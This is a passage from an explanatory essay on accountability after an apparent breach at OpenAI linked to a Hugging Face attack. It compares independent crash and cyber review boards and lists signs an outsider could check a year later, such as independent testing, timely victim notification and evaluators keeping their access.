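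American aviation has a better arrangement, in which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes without needing an invitation from the airline. Airlines and manufacturers supply facts but do not write the conclusions. The Cyber Safety Review Board did similar work for computer security, though it could not force companies to hand over evidence. In January 2025, the government dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. A court case such as California's can also help establish whether a network is safe, but it is slow.

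### What to look for a year later

A year without another reported breach is weak evidence, since a thief who has copied a model has every reason to keep quiet. For the Hugging Face attack, an outsider could look for better signs in July 2027:

- Testers whom OpenAI did not choose have attacked its repaired systems and published the results, including any successful attacks.
- OpenAI has given a completion date for each repair it promised, such as the tool for halting tests across the company, and an outsider has confirmed that the important ones work.
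- Victims hear about an incident within hours of its discovery, unlike Australia's government in 2026.
- OpenAI finds most incidents before the victims do. A rise in the total number may only mean that its monitoring has improved.
- Evaluators have published something that embarrassed OpenAI and still have their access.
- An evaluator's finding has changed a decision. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group warns that the work may not amount to much if findings carry little weight with the people who decide.
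- OpenAI has kept to a limit it set in advance, even though doing so delayed a model or cost it money.
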